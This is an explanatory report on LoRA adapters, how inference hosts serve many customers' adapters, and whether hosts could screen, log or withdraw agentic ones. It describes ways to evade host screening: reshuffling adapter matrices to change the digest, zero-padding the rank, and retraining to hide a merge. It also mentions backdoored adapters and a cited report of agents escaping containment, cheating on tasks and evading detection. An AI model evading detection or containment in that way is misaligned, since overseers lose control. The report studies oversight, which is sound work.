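# Screening and logging user-uploaded adapters at AI inference providers

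## Adapters, agents and the companies that host them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Some developers publish these weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. One cheap way to alter it is to train an adapter, a small file of additional weights that changes how the published model, called the base model, behaves. People train adapters to make a model sort financial news, write chip designs or perform better at long tasks that involve operating software.

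Large base models need expensive hardware, so many people who own an adapter never run the model themselves. They give the adapter to an inference provider, or host, a company that keeps base models loaded on its own or rented machines and answers requests over the internet. A host could check an adapter before agreeing to run it, keep records of how customers use it, and stop serving it if something goes wrong. These powers could help govern AI agents built from open models, but how much they would help depends on what a host can tell from the adapter file and the traffic, and on how easily customers can do without a host.

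### The low-rank adapter

The usual method for making an adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft and described in *LoRA* (2021). *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for adapting large models on a small budget.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices. At each layer the model holds a list of numbers x that represents the text so far, multiplies it by a matrix W and passes the result on. Ordinary fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, changes every entry of W. LoRA leaves W frozen, exactly as the developer published it, and learns a separate correction to add to it. The correction has to be the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer now computes

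h = Wx + BAx

where h is the layer's output. If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, which gives their product the same shape as W. The number r is the rank. It limits what the correction can do: whatever values training puts into B and A, the correction can shift the layer's output in at most r independent directions. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model, and from there it adjusts only A and B. (In practice the software also multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor.)

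A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 entries each, so the adapter adds 131,072 weights, about 0.8% of the original number. In general, an adapter adds r(d + k) weights, while an unrestricted correction would add d × k. Doubling the rank doubles the number of added weights. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* gives the example of rank 32, where the same matrix needs 262,144 extra weights, and puts adapter files at tens of megabytes.

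The saving can be much larger on a bigger model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two of the matrices in each layer and shrank the file for one customised version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions take about 354 gigabytes of storage, including the base model, instead of 35 terabytes. Companies can make a business of hosting other people's adapters largely because the files are so small.

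A small file can still have a large effect. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs to learn a new task is simple (low-rank), and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3. Their tasks, such as summarising conversations and translating questions into database queries, were very different from running an office workflow, but later work has used ranks of 16 and 32 for office workflows too.

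An adapter is a correction to one particular W, so it can't run without that base model. Weights & Biases' *Introducing Serverless LoRA Inference* compares it to a "git diff", a record of the changes between two versions of a program. The adapter's owner can also merge it into the base model by computing W + BA once and saving the result, which is an ordinary full-size model with no separate adapter file to inspect. Hosts can either serve adapters merged in this way (merged serving) or keep them separate and run them on one shared copy of the base model (shared serving).

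### What happens in one step of an agent

A language model produces text and nothing else. To get it to do anything, somebody has to connect the text to other software.

Suppose a user wants to know which suppliers raised their prices last year. A program called the harness sends the model this request, along with a list of the tools it may use and the arguments each tool takes. The model might respond with a line such as read_file("invoices.csv"), which is only text in a format that the harness recognises. The harness then opens the file, adds its contents to the conversation as more text, and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes another tool call or a final answer. This repeated loop is called an agent. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful runs on its office training tasks typically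 took 30 to 40 tool-calling turns and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.

An agentic adapter is trained to make a model better at multi-step tasks that use tools. For example, *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) describes a reward that gives 0.2 for a valid output format, 0.3 for naming the right tool and 0.5 for the right arguments, and also gives credit for recognising that a request needs no tool. This reward scores only the text the model produces. The adapter contains no tools and no instructions for reaching them. Its matrices have the same shape as those of a poetry adapter of equal rank on the same layers, so telling the two apart requires some kind of test.

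The harness usually runs on the customer's side. In Weights & Biases' sample code for customers, the customer's program sends a list of messages to the company's servers and prints the text they return. To build an agent, the customer would add the loop and the tools to that program. So the host receives and returns text, while the customer's machine opens the file, sends the email or runs the command.

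The host processes every tool call, because the model writes them on its hardware, and most of the results, because the customer's harness sends them back for the next step. Together they form a fairly full account of what the agent did, but the customer's program wrote the results. If the model writes a call to transfer money and the harness returns "ok", the host cannot tell from the text whether money moved or the customer was testing against a dummy account.

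### Why anyone would govern an add-on

Several proposals aim to reduce the risks of AI by keeping it a tool. In *Close the Gates*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) argued against developing superhuman general-purpose AI at all. A later version of the essay, *Keep The Future Human*, proposes building "Tool AI" instead. Its chapter "Engineering the future" says such AI may be autonomous, general or highly capable, and with great care may combine two of these properties, but never all three at full strength. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that answers questions by estimating probabilities and keeps no memory between questions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) takes a narrower position, distinguishing levels of agency and opposing the highest, at which humans keep no control.

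The worry has become more concrete this year. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September 2026, pointed to recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection. These incidents are a reason to be careful with capable agents in general, but they don't show that customers' adapters have done harm.

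Limits that a developer builds into a model may not last after release. Aguirre concedes in his chapter that once a powerful system is released for general use and modification, its built-in safety measures are "likely removable". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists hostile actors turning a non-agentic AI into an agent as one way a rogue system could arise. A US bill from September 2026, which has not become law, would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, including any system that "can easily be modified" to do so, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Under wording like that, whether a released model is banned could depend on what other people can train on top of it.

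However, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also explains how one could convert its Scientist AI into an agent by feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into the next query. This loop is a harness and requires no training, so someone who wants to turn a tool into an agent can start without an adapter. The adapter still matters because a loop accomplishes little if the model is bad at using tools.

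### How much an adapter adds

An August 2026 study by Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI shows what agent training can involve. They trained a rank-32 adapter for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion weights that uses about 10 billion of them at a time. The 363 training tasks involved spreadsheets, calendars, file systems, web browsers and similar tools, and none involved software engineering.

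The base model rarely solved these tasks even in four attempts, so trial and error would have had few successes to build on at first. The team therefore started by training the adapter to imitate 3,000 high-scoring runs by a second open model, Kimi K2.6. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model attempted each task, a grading program calculated what fraction of the requirements the final files met, and training adjusted the adapter to make the better attempts more likely. Attempts that met less than half the requirements could still receive a small reward for making tool calls, using several different tools and finishing normally, so training partly rewarded the model simply for being active.

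The team then tested the model on five outside benchmarks, whose tasks it had kept out of training.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Base model | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | long tasks across many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | helping a user by means of tools | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | writing correct tool calls | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | fixing problems in real software | 20.5% | 26.3% |
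| Terminal-Bench 2 | command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% |

These figures come from a single training run and have no error bars, so the smaller gains could be partly noise. The Toolathlon gain is the largest but also the hardest to interpret, because the training tasks reused some of that benchmark's tools. Although the adapter was trained on office work, it also made the model better at programming and changed how the model approached it. The share of SWE-Bench Pro runs in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. A customer could therefore describe this adapter's training data honestly to a host, and the host would still not learn everything the adapter improves.

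The base model was already a passable agent, so the adapter improved an existing ability rather than creating a new one. Models that start out weaker show larger gains. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the web page of a commercial service that trains LoRA adapters, reports that the data company AfterQuery raised the score of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, from 3.1% to 17.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Another customer, Mercor, doubled the number of professional tasks that Nemotron 3 Ultra fully solved, from 55 to 110 out of 480. Both companies sell training material and have a strong incentive to publicise their best results, but the Surge AI work also showed an improvement.

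Such training no longer requires owning a cluster. The Surge AI team used 64 high-end processors for reinforcement learning, but a Tinker customer can write the training loop on an ordinary computer and have the service do the heavy computation. Tinker opened to everyone in December 2025 and added Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, at the same time (SiliconANGLE, 2025). *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) describes rank-16 adapters that an agent switches between as it works. Training and testing for the paper's main results took about two days in total, nearly all of it on Tinker.

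Most of this is plainly commercial. The customers Tinker showcases build agents that search company documents or the web, and a rule that treated every agentic adapter as suspect would mainly affect them.

### Hosts as a control point

One company can train an adapter and another can run it. Tinker lets customers download any checkpoint they have saved, and Weights & Biases accepts adapters from a customer's own machines or from a third party. The customer uploads the file and names it in a request along with the base model. The host then loads the adapter onto a copy of the base model that is already running and returns the answer. A host that did not train the adapter may know only what the customer discloses about its training.

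A company is a control point for an activity if the activity has to pass through it, it can see the features of the activity that matter, and it can refuse. A bank is a control point for wire transfers because the money moves through its books, it knows the payer, the payee and the amount, and it can decline the transfer. A paper mill is not a control point for forged letters, even though every forger needs paper, because the mill never sees what anyone writes on it. A company has to meet all three conditions because seeing an activity is no use if the company can't stop it, and refusing achieves little if customers can go elsewhere.

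Hosts meet the condition of refusal most easily, because they run the machines and an adapter does nothing on them until their software loads it. Their view is partial. They hold the adapter file and handle the text, but the file is a matrix of numbers that doesn't show what the adapter is for, and the agent's actions happen on somebody else's computer. Passage looks like the weakest of the three, because the base models are public and customers can keep their own copies of their adapters. Customers use a host mainly to avoid the cost and trouble of self-hosting, which means running the base model and the adapter on hardware they own or rent.

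## How one server runs many customers' adapters

If a host loaded a separate copy of the same base model for each of a thousand customers, the copies would differ only slightly and most would sit idle. Predibase calculated in *Serve 100+ Fine-Tuned LLMs with LoRA Exchange on One GPU* (2023) that renting a machine from Amazon around the clock for one customised Llama model with 7 billion weights cost about $900 a month, however rarely anyone used it. Shared serving cuts this cost by loading the base model once and applying each customer's adapter only to that customer's requests. The server therefore has to keep the adapters separate and identify which one each request needs, and a host can use both functions to control adapters.

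### How much memory adapters need

Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers. Each layer has four matrices, called the attention projections, that help the model combine information from different parts of the text. Two of them are 4,096 by 4,096, and the other two are 4,096 by 1,024. A rank-16 adapter adds 131,072 weights to each of the larger matrices, as in the earlier example, and 16 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 81,920 to each of the smaller ones. The total is 425,984 weights per layer, or about 13.6 million across all 32 layers. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the adapter takes up 27 megabytes.

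A thousand such adapters need about 27 gigabytes and the base model needs 16, for a total of 43 gigabytes. A thousand merged copies of the model would need 16 terabytes. A high-end GPU, the type of processor that runs these models, may have 80 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for the base model and all the adapters. But it also needs space for the KV cache, the intermediate results that the model keeps for every token of every conversation in progress. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) puts this cache at 0.16 gigabytes per 1,024 tokens for the same Llama model. An agent's 80,000-token conversation would therefore take up more than 10 gigabytes, as much as several hundred adapters. This gives a host that serves agents a strong reason to keep idle adapters outside GPU memory.

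Adapters can take much more memory on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative sub-networks (experts) and send each token through only a few of them. An adapter that covers the experts needs separate matrices for each one. Chen and colleagues calculated that a rank-64 adapter takes 0.21 gigabytes for Llama 3 8B and 6.18 gigabytes for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each layer. A hundred gigabytes of memory would hold 474 of the Llama adapters or 16 of the Qwen adapters. Surge AI's office-work adapter is also built on a mixture-of-experts model.

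### One step of a mixed batch

A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory. Reading the weights takes longer than multiplying by them, so the GPU can process a batch of requests in little more time than it needs for one. Chen, Ye and colleagues found in *Punica* (2023) that raising the number of requests from 1 to 32 lengthened a step from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts, and from 17 to 34 for long ones.

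This saving disappears if every customer has a merged model, because 32 requests might then need 32 different sets of weights. Keeping the adapters separate brings it back. Papers on serving usually write x to the left of the matrices, so the formula for a layer becomes

h = xW + xAB

A shrinks x to r numbers, then B expands them back to full width. The first term involves only the base model, so the server can calculate it for all customers together.

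Suppose four requests arrive at once. Two come from an insurer and name its adapter for sorting claims, the third names an agentic adapter, and the fourth asks for the plain base model. At each adapted matrix, the server does the following:

1. It stacks the four lists x as the rows of one table and multiplies the whole table by W.
2. It multiplies the insurer's two rows by the A and then the B of the insurer's adapter, and the third row by the A and B of the agentic adapter. It skips the fourth row.
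3. It adds these results to the matching rows of xW and passes the sums on.

After the last layer, each row produces the next token for its request, and the cycle repeats. Between tokens, the server can add new requests to the batch, and it removes finished ones.

At rank 16, the adapter needs only a small fraction of the multiplications that W does, but they are hard to run efficiently because the matrices are scattered around memory and a GPU handles many tiny jobs badly. Punica's main contribution is a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, for this job. It receives a list of which rows belong to which adapter and processes them all together, first for the A matrices and then for the B matrices. For 64 requests, the two passes took 40 microseconds when everyone used the same adapter and 116 when everyone used a different one. This difference is small compared with the time a whole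 layer takes.

Chen and colleagues reported that their system, Punica, had 12 times the throughput of existing systems while adding 2 milliseconds per token. Most of that gap arose because the existing systems could only batch requests for the same adapter, so they processed the queue almost one request at a time. In a harder comparison, vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, produced 1,140 tokens a second running a Llama model with 7 billion weights and no adapters. Punica produced 1,044 with adapters, whatever the mix of adapters requested.

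For these tests, the Punica team filled its adapters with random numbers, because the values don't affect the speed. A server will run any adapter that has the right shape for its base model, whatever numbers it contains. For some mixture-of-experts adapters, vLLM doesn't verify the layout of the file either, according to its documentation page *LoRA Adapters*. It accepts whatever layout the caller declares, and a wrong declaration produces garbage without an error message. The host has to add any check on what an adapter does as a separate step.

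### Where the adapters wait

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) stores all adapters in the machine's main memory, which is usually larger and cheaper than GPU memory, and copies to the GPU only the ones that the current batch needs. While that batch is running, the system checks the queue of waiting requests and fetches the next adapters. Chen and colleagues estimated that copying a whole adapter takes 2 milliseconds, while producing one token takes around 30.

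As adapters and KV caches of different sizes come and go, they can leave gaps in the GPU's memory that are too small to use. S-LoRA prevents this with unified paging, which divides the free memory into equal pages and uses the same pool for both. Each page holds as many numbers as the list x, for example 4,096. A cache table for S tokens takes S pages and an adapter matrix of rank R takes R pages, so a rank-16 matrix takes the same space as 16 tokens in one cache table. Adapters and caches can use any free page, and an adapter's pages don't have to be next to each other. Sheng and colleagues adapted Punica's kernels to collect the scattered pages and to handle several ranks in one batch without padding the smaller adapters with zeros.

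Predibase's system, LoRAX, came out the same autumn and takes fetching on demand further. It starts with only the base model and loads each adapter when the first request for it arrives, which took about 200 milliseconds in Predibase's experience. Each adapter has its own queue, so other customers' requests continue while it loads. When the GPU fills up, LoRAX moves the least recently used adapter to main memory and later to disk. If necessary, it deletes the adapter from disk and downloads it again at the next request. LoRAX uses a mask to apply the right adapter to each row of a mixed batch, and it rotates the active adapters so that a busy one can't block a rarely used one.

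In 2023, Sheng and colleagues compared S-LoRA with two alternatives on one 80-gigabyte GPU. The first used vLLM, which did not support adapters at the time, to run a separate copy of the model with each adapter merged in. The second used PEFT, a standard programming library for adapters, and switched adapters between batches. The figures are requests per second for a Llama model with 7 billion weights and rank-8 adapters.

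| Adapters | S-LoRA | Merged copies | Switching between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | out of memory | not tested |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | out of memory | not tested |

S-LoRA's throughput fell by only 5% to 6% when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000. The drop was small because the number of adapters in use at any moment depends on the batch size, and the rest sit in main memory without slowing anything down. The test used artificial traffic and models that are small by today's standards, but vLLM has since built in the same approach.

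### Larger fleets and larger adapters

By 2025, companies were spreading adapters over clusters of servers. In *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied an unnamed "Company X" with more than a thousand adapters in production. They found that a mixed batch runs at the pace of its largest adapter. When rank-8 and rank-128 adapters shared a server, the 95th-percentile wait for the first token of rank-8 requests rose by 84%.

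LoRAServe puts adapters of similar rank on the same servers and rearranges them as demand changes. On the company's traffic, it handled up to twice as many requests as S-LoRA within the same time limit, with first-token waits up to nine times shorter, and it could do the same work with up to 50% fewer GPUs. It handled up to 20% more requests than Toppings, a more recent system. The recorded traffic went to only five adapters, which the team split into between 50 and 200 artificial ones, so the gains are less certain for a provider with a thousand customers.

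InfiniLoRA, presented in November 2026, moves the adapters off the model's servers and onto a separate adapter server. At each expert layer, the model servers calculate xW, send x to the adapter server over a fast network, and receive xAB in return. At first, this traffic slowed responses. In one test, the 95th-percentile wait for the first token rose from 0.78 to 0.99 seconds. The team then ran the network transfers at the same time as the model servers' own calculations. Across five mixture-of-experts models, the finished system handled on average 3.05 times as many requests as S-LoRA within strict time limits, and it raised the share of adapters that met those limits by 54.0%.

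This design gathers every adapter in one place, which should make it easier for a host to keep an inventory and remove entries from it. However, the adapter server receives no text, only lists of numbers from the middle of the model. The prompts and answers pass through other machines, so the host has to combine records from both to know which adapter produced which answer.

Hosts can also save memory by shrinking each customer's file. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the host uses public data to train a shared correction for a field such as coding, and keeps it on the GPU. Each customer then trains only a tiny file of rank 1 or 2 on top. Memory per adapter falls by a factor of up to 16, and throughput rises by up to 51% when the connection between main memory and GPU is the bottleneck. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the shared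 part and a rank-1 file together scored 56.9%, compared with 53.9% for an ordinary rank-16 adapter.

A host that used this method would have to test the customer's file together with the shared correction, because the file does little by itself. The host would also learn almost nothing from the file's size or rank. vLLM lets operators cap the rank of the adapters they accept, mainly to save memory, but such a cap is not a reliable limit on ability. A file that depends on the host's shared correction is harder to use elsewhere, unless the host publishes the correction too. Li and colleagues also criticise earlier methods that update the shared part whenever a new customer's data arrives, because this silently changes every existing customer's adapter. A safety test could then go out of date even though the customer had changed nothing.

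### Merged serving

Shared serving requires an extra calculation for every adapted matrix and every token. Merging is faster when a server runs only one adapter, because the merged model does the same work per token as the base model. Sheng and colleagues also tested a server that merged one adapter at a time and swapped it for another when too many requests were waiting. This server outperformed S-LoRA with one adapter but fell behind with more than two. *Recipe for Serving Thousands of Concurrent LoRA Adapters*, LMSYS's plainer account of the same work, attributes the slowdown to GPU idle time during swaps.

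A host can avoid the swaps by giving a merged model its own machines, if the model gets enough traffic to keep them busy. In one week of October 2025, for example, the five busiest adapters on one of Company X's base models in one region received more than 70% of the requests. Jaiswal and colleagues note that the company could merge these adapters and run them on dedicated servers. If it did, records that covered only separately loaded adapters would miss most of that traffic.

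Serving software treats a merged model like any other, so how much the host knows about the adapter depends on who merged it. A host that does the merging itself receives the adapter file and can keep a copy, along with a record of which deployment it went into. If the customer merges the adapter before uploading, the host receives only the full model.

In that case, a host that recognises the base model can subtract the published W from the uploaded matrix, which gives AB again apart from rounding errors. A difference of such low rank would be strong evidence of a merged adapter. The customer could hide the merge by training all the weights a little further, which would make the result look like ordinary fine-tuning. The host could still study the difference, but it would be as large as the model itself.

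### The adapter identifier

In shared serving, every request for an adapted model has to name its adapter so that the server can apply the right A and B. A request to Punica consists of an adapter identifier and a prompt. LoRAX has a field named adapter_id, and vLLM takes the adapter's name in the field that would otherwise name the base model.

The same identifier is useful in other parts of the system. Kubernetes is software that manages clusters of servers, and its guide *Serve multiple LoRA adapters* shows how to register adapters by name at a gateway, which directs each request before it reaches a model. vLLM's *Prefix Caching* explains that a server that saves its intermediate results for a prompt for reuse labels them with the adapter's ID, since results from one adapter would be wrong for another. LoRAServe keeps a table of which servers hold which adapter and counts the requests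 for each adapter to predict demand. The Company X data that Jaiswal and colleagues used list the adapter, time, prompt length and answer length for every request.

Hosts built all this to save money, but they could also use it to control adapters. A host could limit how many requests an adapter receives, detect a sudden jump in its traffic, or refuse it at the gateway, all without reading prompts. According to Predibase's documentation, LoRAX checks a customer's permission to use a private adapter on every request, even when the adapter is already in memory. The check doesn't examine what the adapter does, but a host could also consult a list of withdrawn adapters at that point.

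But the identifier is only a name, and the weights behind it can change. vLLM lets an operator load new weights under an existing name while the server is running. This feature is meant for reinforcement learning, where training produces a new version of the adapter every few minutes or hours. If a log shows the same name in March and in April, the host can't conclude that the same adapter was running both times. The software company Red Hat, in *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026), advises its customers to pin each approved adapter by its SHA-256 digest instead. The digest is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one.

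A digest can confirm that a file is the approved one, but it is a poor way to catch a banned adapter, because changing a single weight gives the file a new digest. A customer can even change the weights without altering the adapter's behaviour. For any invertible r × r matrix M other than the identity, replacing A and B with AM and M⁻¹B changes the stored matrices but leaves their product AB the same. To recognise a banned adapter after such a change, the host would have to compare the products, and a short additional training run might be enough to make that comparison unreliable too.

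LoRAX also lets a customer blend several adapters in one request. Predibase's *Merging Adapters* gives the example of combining an adapter that is good at mathematics with one that explains things well. The default method is a weighted average of their parameters. The request includes every adapter's identifier, so a log would be complete, but nobody has uploaded or tested the blend itself. A thousand adapters make 499,500 possible pairs, even before the customer picks the weights. If a host relies on screening adapters one at a time, it should probably switch this feature off. An agent that switches adapters between steps causes a milder version of the problem. Each request has one clear adapter identifier, but the host needs the customer's account details to see that the requests belong to the same run.

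### Servers that fetch adapters on request

Screening at upload misses any adapter that the server downloads itself. By default, LoRAX looks for an adapter on the Hugging Face Hub, the largest public repository of open models, and downloads it when a request first names it. vLLM can do this with an optional plugin. NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* describes a similar function in the company's Dynamo serving software, which can load adapters from the Hub, cloud storage or a local disk. If a host let customers use such a function, they could name a public adapter without uploading a file. The host would then have to check the adapter after downloading it and before running it.

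The host has very little time to test an adapter while loading it. LoRAX loads an adapter in about 200 milliseconds, and a test in which the model attempts a set of agent tasks would take far longer. The host could make the first customer wait, or answer at once and run the test afterwards, leaving an untested adapter in use until the test finishes. It could also restrict downloads to adapters it has already tested. vLLM's plugin supports a rough form of this, since the operator has to list the repositories from which it may download. But a repository's owner can replace its files, so an adapter that has dropped out of the cache might have different weights the next time it is downloaded. The host would notice only if it compared digests at every load.

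vLLM's developers warn that nobody should allow adapters to be loaded at runtime in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment, and they describe downloads from remote repositories as insecure. Red Hat recommends loading approved adapters when the server starts and never fetching them from a public hub while it runs. This is sensible advice for a company with a handful of its own adapters. A host whose customers bring new adapters all day can't restart its servers for each one, but it can copy every file into its own storage first, test it there, record the digest, and allow its servers to load from that storage and nowhere else. The servers can then still fetch adapters in milliseconds, and a customer who wants to use a public adapter has to wait for the test only if nobody has asked for that version before.

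## What hosts accept and check at upload

Together AI, Fireworks AI, Weights & Biases, Cloudflare, DeepInfra and Nebius accept adapters that customers trained elsewhere. The checks described in their upload guides cover whether a file will run. None of the guides describes a test of how an adapter changes the model's behavior, though the companies may run such tests without publishing them.

At Together AI, the customer first creates a record that names the adapter and its base model, then sends the weights and a short configuration file from their computer, a Hugging Face repository or cloud storage. DeepInfra customers only fill in a form with the name of a Hugging Face repository, plus an access token if the repository is private, according to Aitzhan (2024), *Inference LoRA adapter model*, though the procedure may have changed since then. Nebius' *Custom model weights* tells customers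 to contact the support team, which has to enable access first. Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters*, last updated in August 2026, gives the tightest published limits.

| Host | Outside adapters | File and rank limits | Serving | Price | Published checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | yes | safetensors format; no rank limit stated | merged, dedicated | charge for reserved machines | file format, fit with base model |
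| Fireworks AI | yes | .safetensors or .bin; rank 4 to 64 | merged or shared on dedicated machines; serverless for some base models | per GPU-second if dedicated, per token if serverless | validation before deployment; required files and settings |
| Weights & Biases | yes | PEFT format; no rank limit stated | shared, serverless | normal token price plus storage | format and base-model name required; no test described |
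| Cloudflare | yes | safetensors format; rank up to 32; under 300 MB; 100 per account | shared, serverless | free during open beta | limits on file name, type, size and rank |
| DeepInfra | yes, from Hugging Face | none stated | shared, serverless | 50% above the base model | none described |
| Nebius | on request | none stated | dedicated | charge for reserved machines | none described |

### Limits on rank and size

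Cloudflare has loosened all three limits given in an earlier version of its *Using LoRA adapters*, which were rank 8, 100 megabytes and 30 adapters per account. The agentic adapters from Surge AI and the SLAaaT paper, with ranks of 32 and 16, are within the current rank limits at both Cloudflare and Fireworks AI. File size isn't much of an obstacle for small base models either, since the Llama 3 8B adapter from the earlier example would take only 54 megabytes even at rank 32.

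Fireworks AI's minimum rank of 4 would exclude the rank-1 and rank-2 files that Li and colleagues proposed, but a customer could get around it by adding rows of zeros to A and columns of zeros to B until the file's nominal rank is 4. The product BA would not change.

A host's choice of base models probably excludes more agentic adapters than its file limits do. Cloudflare requires an adapter's configuration file to name Mistral, Gemma or Llama as the model family, and its examples use models with about 7 billion weights. Surge AI's office-work adapter couldn't run there because it needs a much larger Qwen model.

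Other hosts seek customers who build agents. Fireworks AI's *Changelog* lists LoRA training for the open model GLM 5.3 from September 2026 and describes the model as "built for complex coding and long-horizon agents". Weights & Biases advertised its adapter service with the example of an email agent. In the company's own tests, a small Qwen model it trained by reinforcement learning reached 96% accuracy, against 86% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost one-fourteenth as much to run.

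### What validation covers

Together AI automatically checks whether the weights are in the safetensors format and whether the adapter is compatible with its base model. The format check helps protect the host's machines because a safetensors file holds only numbers and labels. The older .bin format, which Fireworks AI accepts alongside safetensors, can contain code that runs when a program opens the file, unless the program loads it in a restricted mode. The compatibility check prevents failed deployments. A backdoored adapter, which makes the model misbehave only when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt, would pass both checks.

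Fireworks AI marks an upload as ready once validation succeeds. For uploaded models that accept images, it also runs a sample image through the model at startup to catch missing or mismatched configuration files. If that run fails, the deployment fails, even if the model can still generate text. This is the only check in the six companies' current guides that clearly involves running the customer's weights.

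When a file fails Together AI's validation, the system reports which rule it broke, how severe the problem is and what went wrong. The company could add a rule that depends on a behavioural test, but that test would be much harder to build than the existing checks. An image test takes one request, while a test of agentic skill needs a harness, tools and tasks that may take dozens of turns.

Weights & Biases can trace an adapter to its training settings if the customer trained it on the platform, because the adapter's address includes a project, a run and a version. If the customer trained it elsewhere, the company requires only the weights, the name of the base model and a storage location. Its sample code requests the version labelled "latest", a label that moves to each new upload.

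Cloudflare doesn't currently let customers change an adapter's files after uploading them, so they have to create a new entry for a revised adapter. This is inconvenient for customers but useful for screening, because the files in an entry stay the same after they are tested. Cloudflare plans to lift this restriction.

Hosts may run safety tests that they don't publish, since AI companies often publish rules without explaining how they enforce them. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that all ten leading model developers it covered disclosed which uses they prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. The survey dates from 2023 and covered developers, not hosts. A host may also have a good reason to keep its tests secret, since customers who know the test can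 train an adapter to pass it.

### What the terms allow

Together AI's terms of service, updated in May 2026, forbid customers from communicating unlawful material, introducing malicious code or using the service to develop a competing product. None of the restrictions mentions agents or uploaded weights, but one bars customers from sending the company "any financial or medical information of any nature". An agent that reads invoices would break this rule during ordinary work, so the rule doesn't help distinguish dangerous agents from useful ones.

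Together AI may also monitor customers' use of the service to check compliance. It may suspend or terminate access for a breach, when the law requires it, or to prevent "a credible risk of harm or liability" to itself or others. The last ground is probably the most useful for controlling adapters, because the company could act on a worrying test result before any harm occurred, even if the customer had broken no rule. It promises to take reasonable steps to give written notice before suspending or terminating access.

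Its right to run the test at all is less clear. The terms define a customer's content as input "in the form of text, images, or prompts" and allow the company to use that content only as necessary to provide the service. If an adapter counts as content, a customer could argue that a safety test goes beyond what the service requires. If it doesn't, this part of the terms neither allows nor forbids the test. A host that planned to screen adapters could resolve this by adding a sentence to its terms that permits testing.

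Together AI's customers must also follow the base model's terms, which override Together AI's own terms if the two conflict. A model developer's ban on certain uses can therefore apply to people who run the model with an adapter on a host's machines.

Fireworks AI has wider discretion. *Acceptable Use Restrictions*, from the independent terms-tracking service ConductAtlas, quotes a July 2026 clause that bars customers from competing with Fireworks AI, benchmarking its service, or using it "otherwise to our detriment or disadvantage". The company may also suspend or delete an account at any time, without notice and for any reason or none, according to ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Termination Without Cause*. ConductAtlas found this type of clause on 267 of the 352 platforms it examined. Such terms let a host remove an adapter at any time but don't require it to look for dangerous ones, and customers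 can't predict what would lead to removal.

The terms of service also make it harder for outsiders to find out what hosts check. Together AI restricts benchmarking too, and it forbids customers from testing the service for vulnerabilities. A researcher who uploaded a deliberately suspicious adapter to see whether the host noticed could be breaking the contract. Hosts could solve this by giving selected researchers permission to run such tests.

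### The move to dedicated machines

In 2025, Nebius customers could upload an adapter of up to 500 megabytes and pay per token to use it on shared machines. Nebius' *deprecation info* set 13 April 2026 as the end date for this service and directed customers to dedicated endpoints, where they reserve GPUs. Another Nebius page still lists base models for serverless adapters, but that page may be out of date. Customers now have to contact the support team before deploying their own weights, so a Nebius employee could ask what an adapter is for. The company describes this contact only as help with access and setup.

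In September 2025, Together AI's *Supported Fine-Tuning Models* still gave instructions for uploading adapters to its serverless service. Under the current guide, customers merge adapters into the base model and deploy the result on dedicated machines. An older version of Fireworks AI's guide, *Custom Models*, ruled out serverless deployment for uploaded adapters, but the company now offers it on request for some base models.

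Speed is one reason to merge an adapter into its base model. Fireworks AI's *Deploying Trained Models* estimates that keeping adapters separate often lengthens the wait for the first token by 10% to 30%. Aitzhan found that models with adapters ran 50% to 60% slower than the base model on DeepInfra. Fireworks AI also can't apply separate adapters to models whose weights it has compressed to 8 or 4 bits, and it compresses many of its models this way by default.

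Another reason is that hosts can remove serverless base models at short notice. On 12 September 2026, Fireworks AI announced that it would remove several, including Kimi K2.6, from its serverless service on 25 September, though dedicated deployments could continue. After such a removal, a customer has to find other machines to run the adapter on or train a new adapter.

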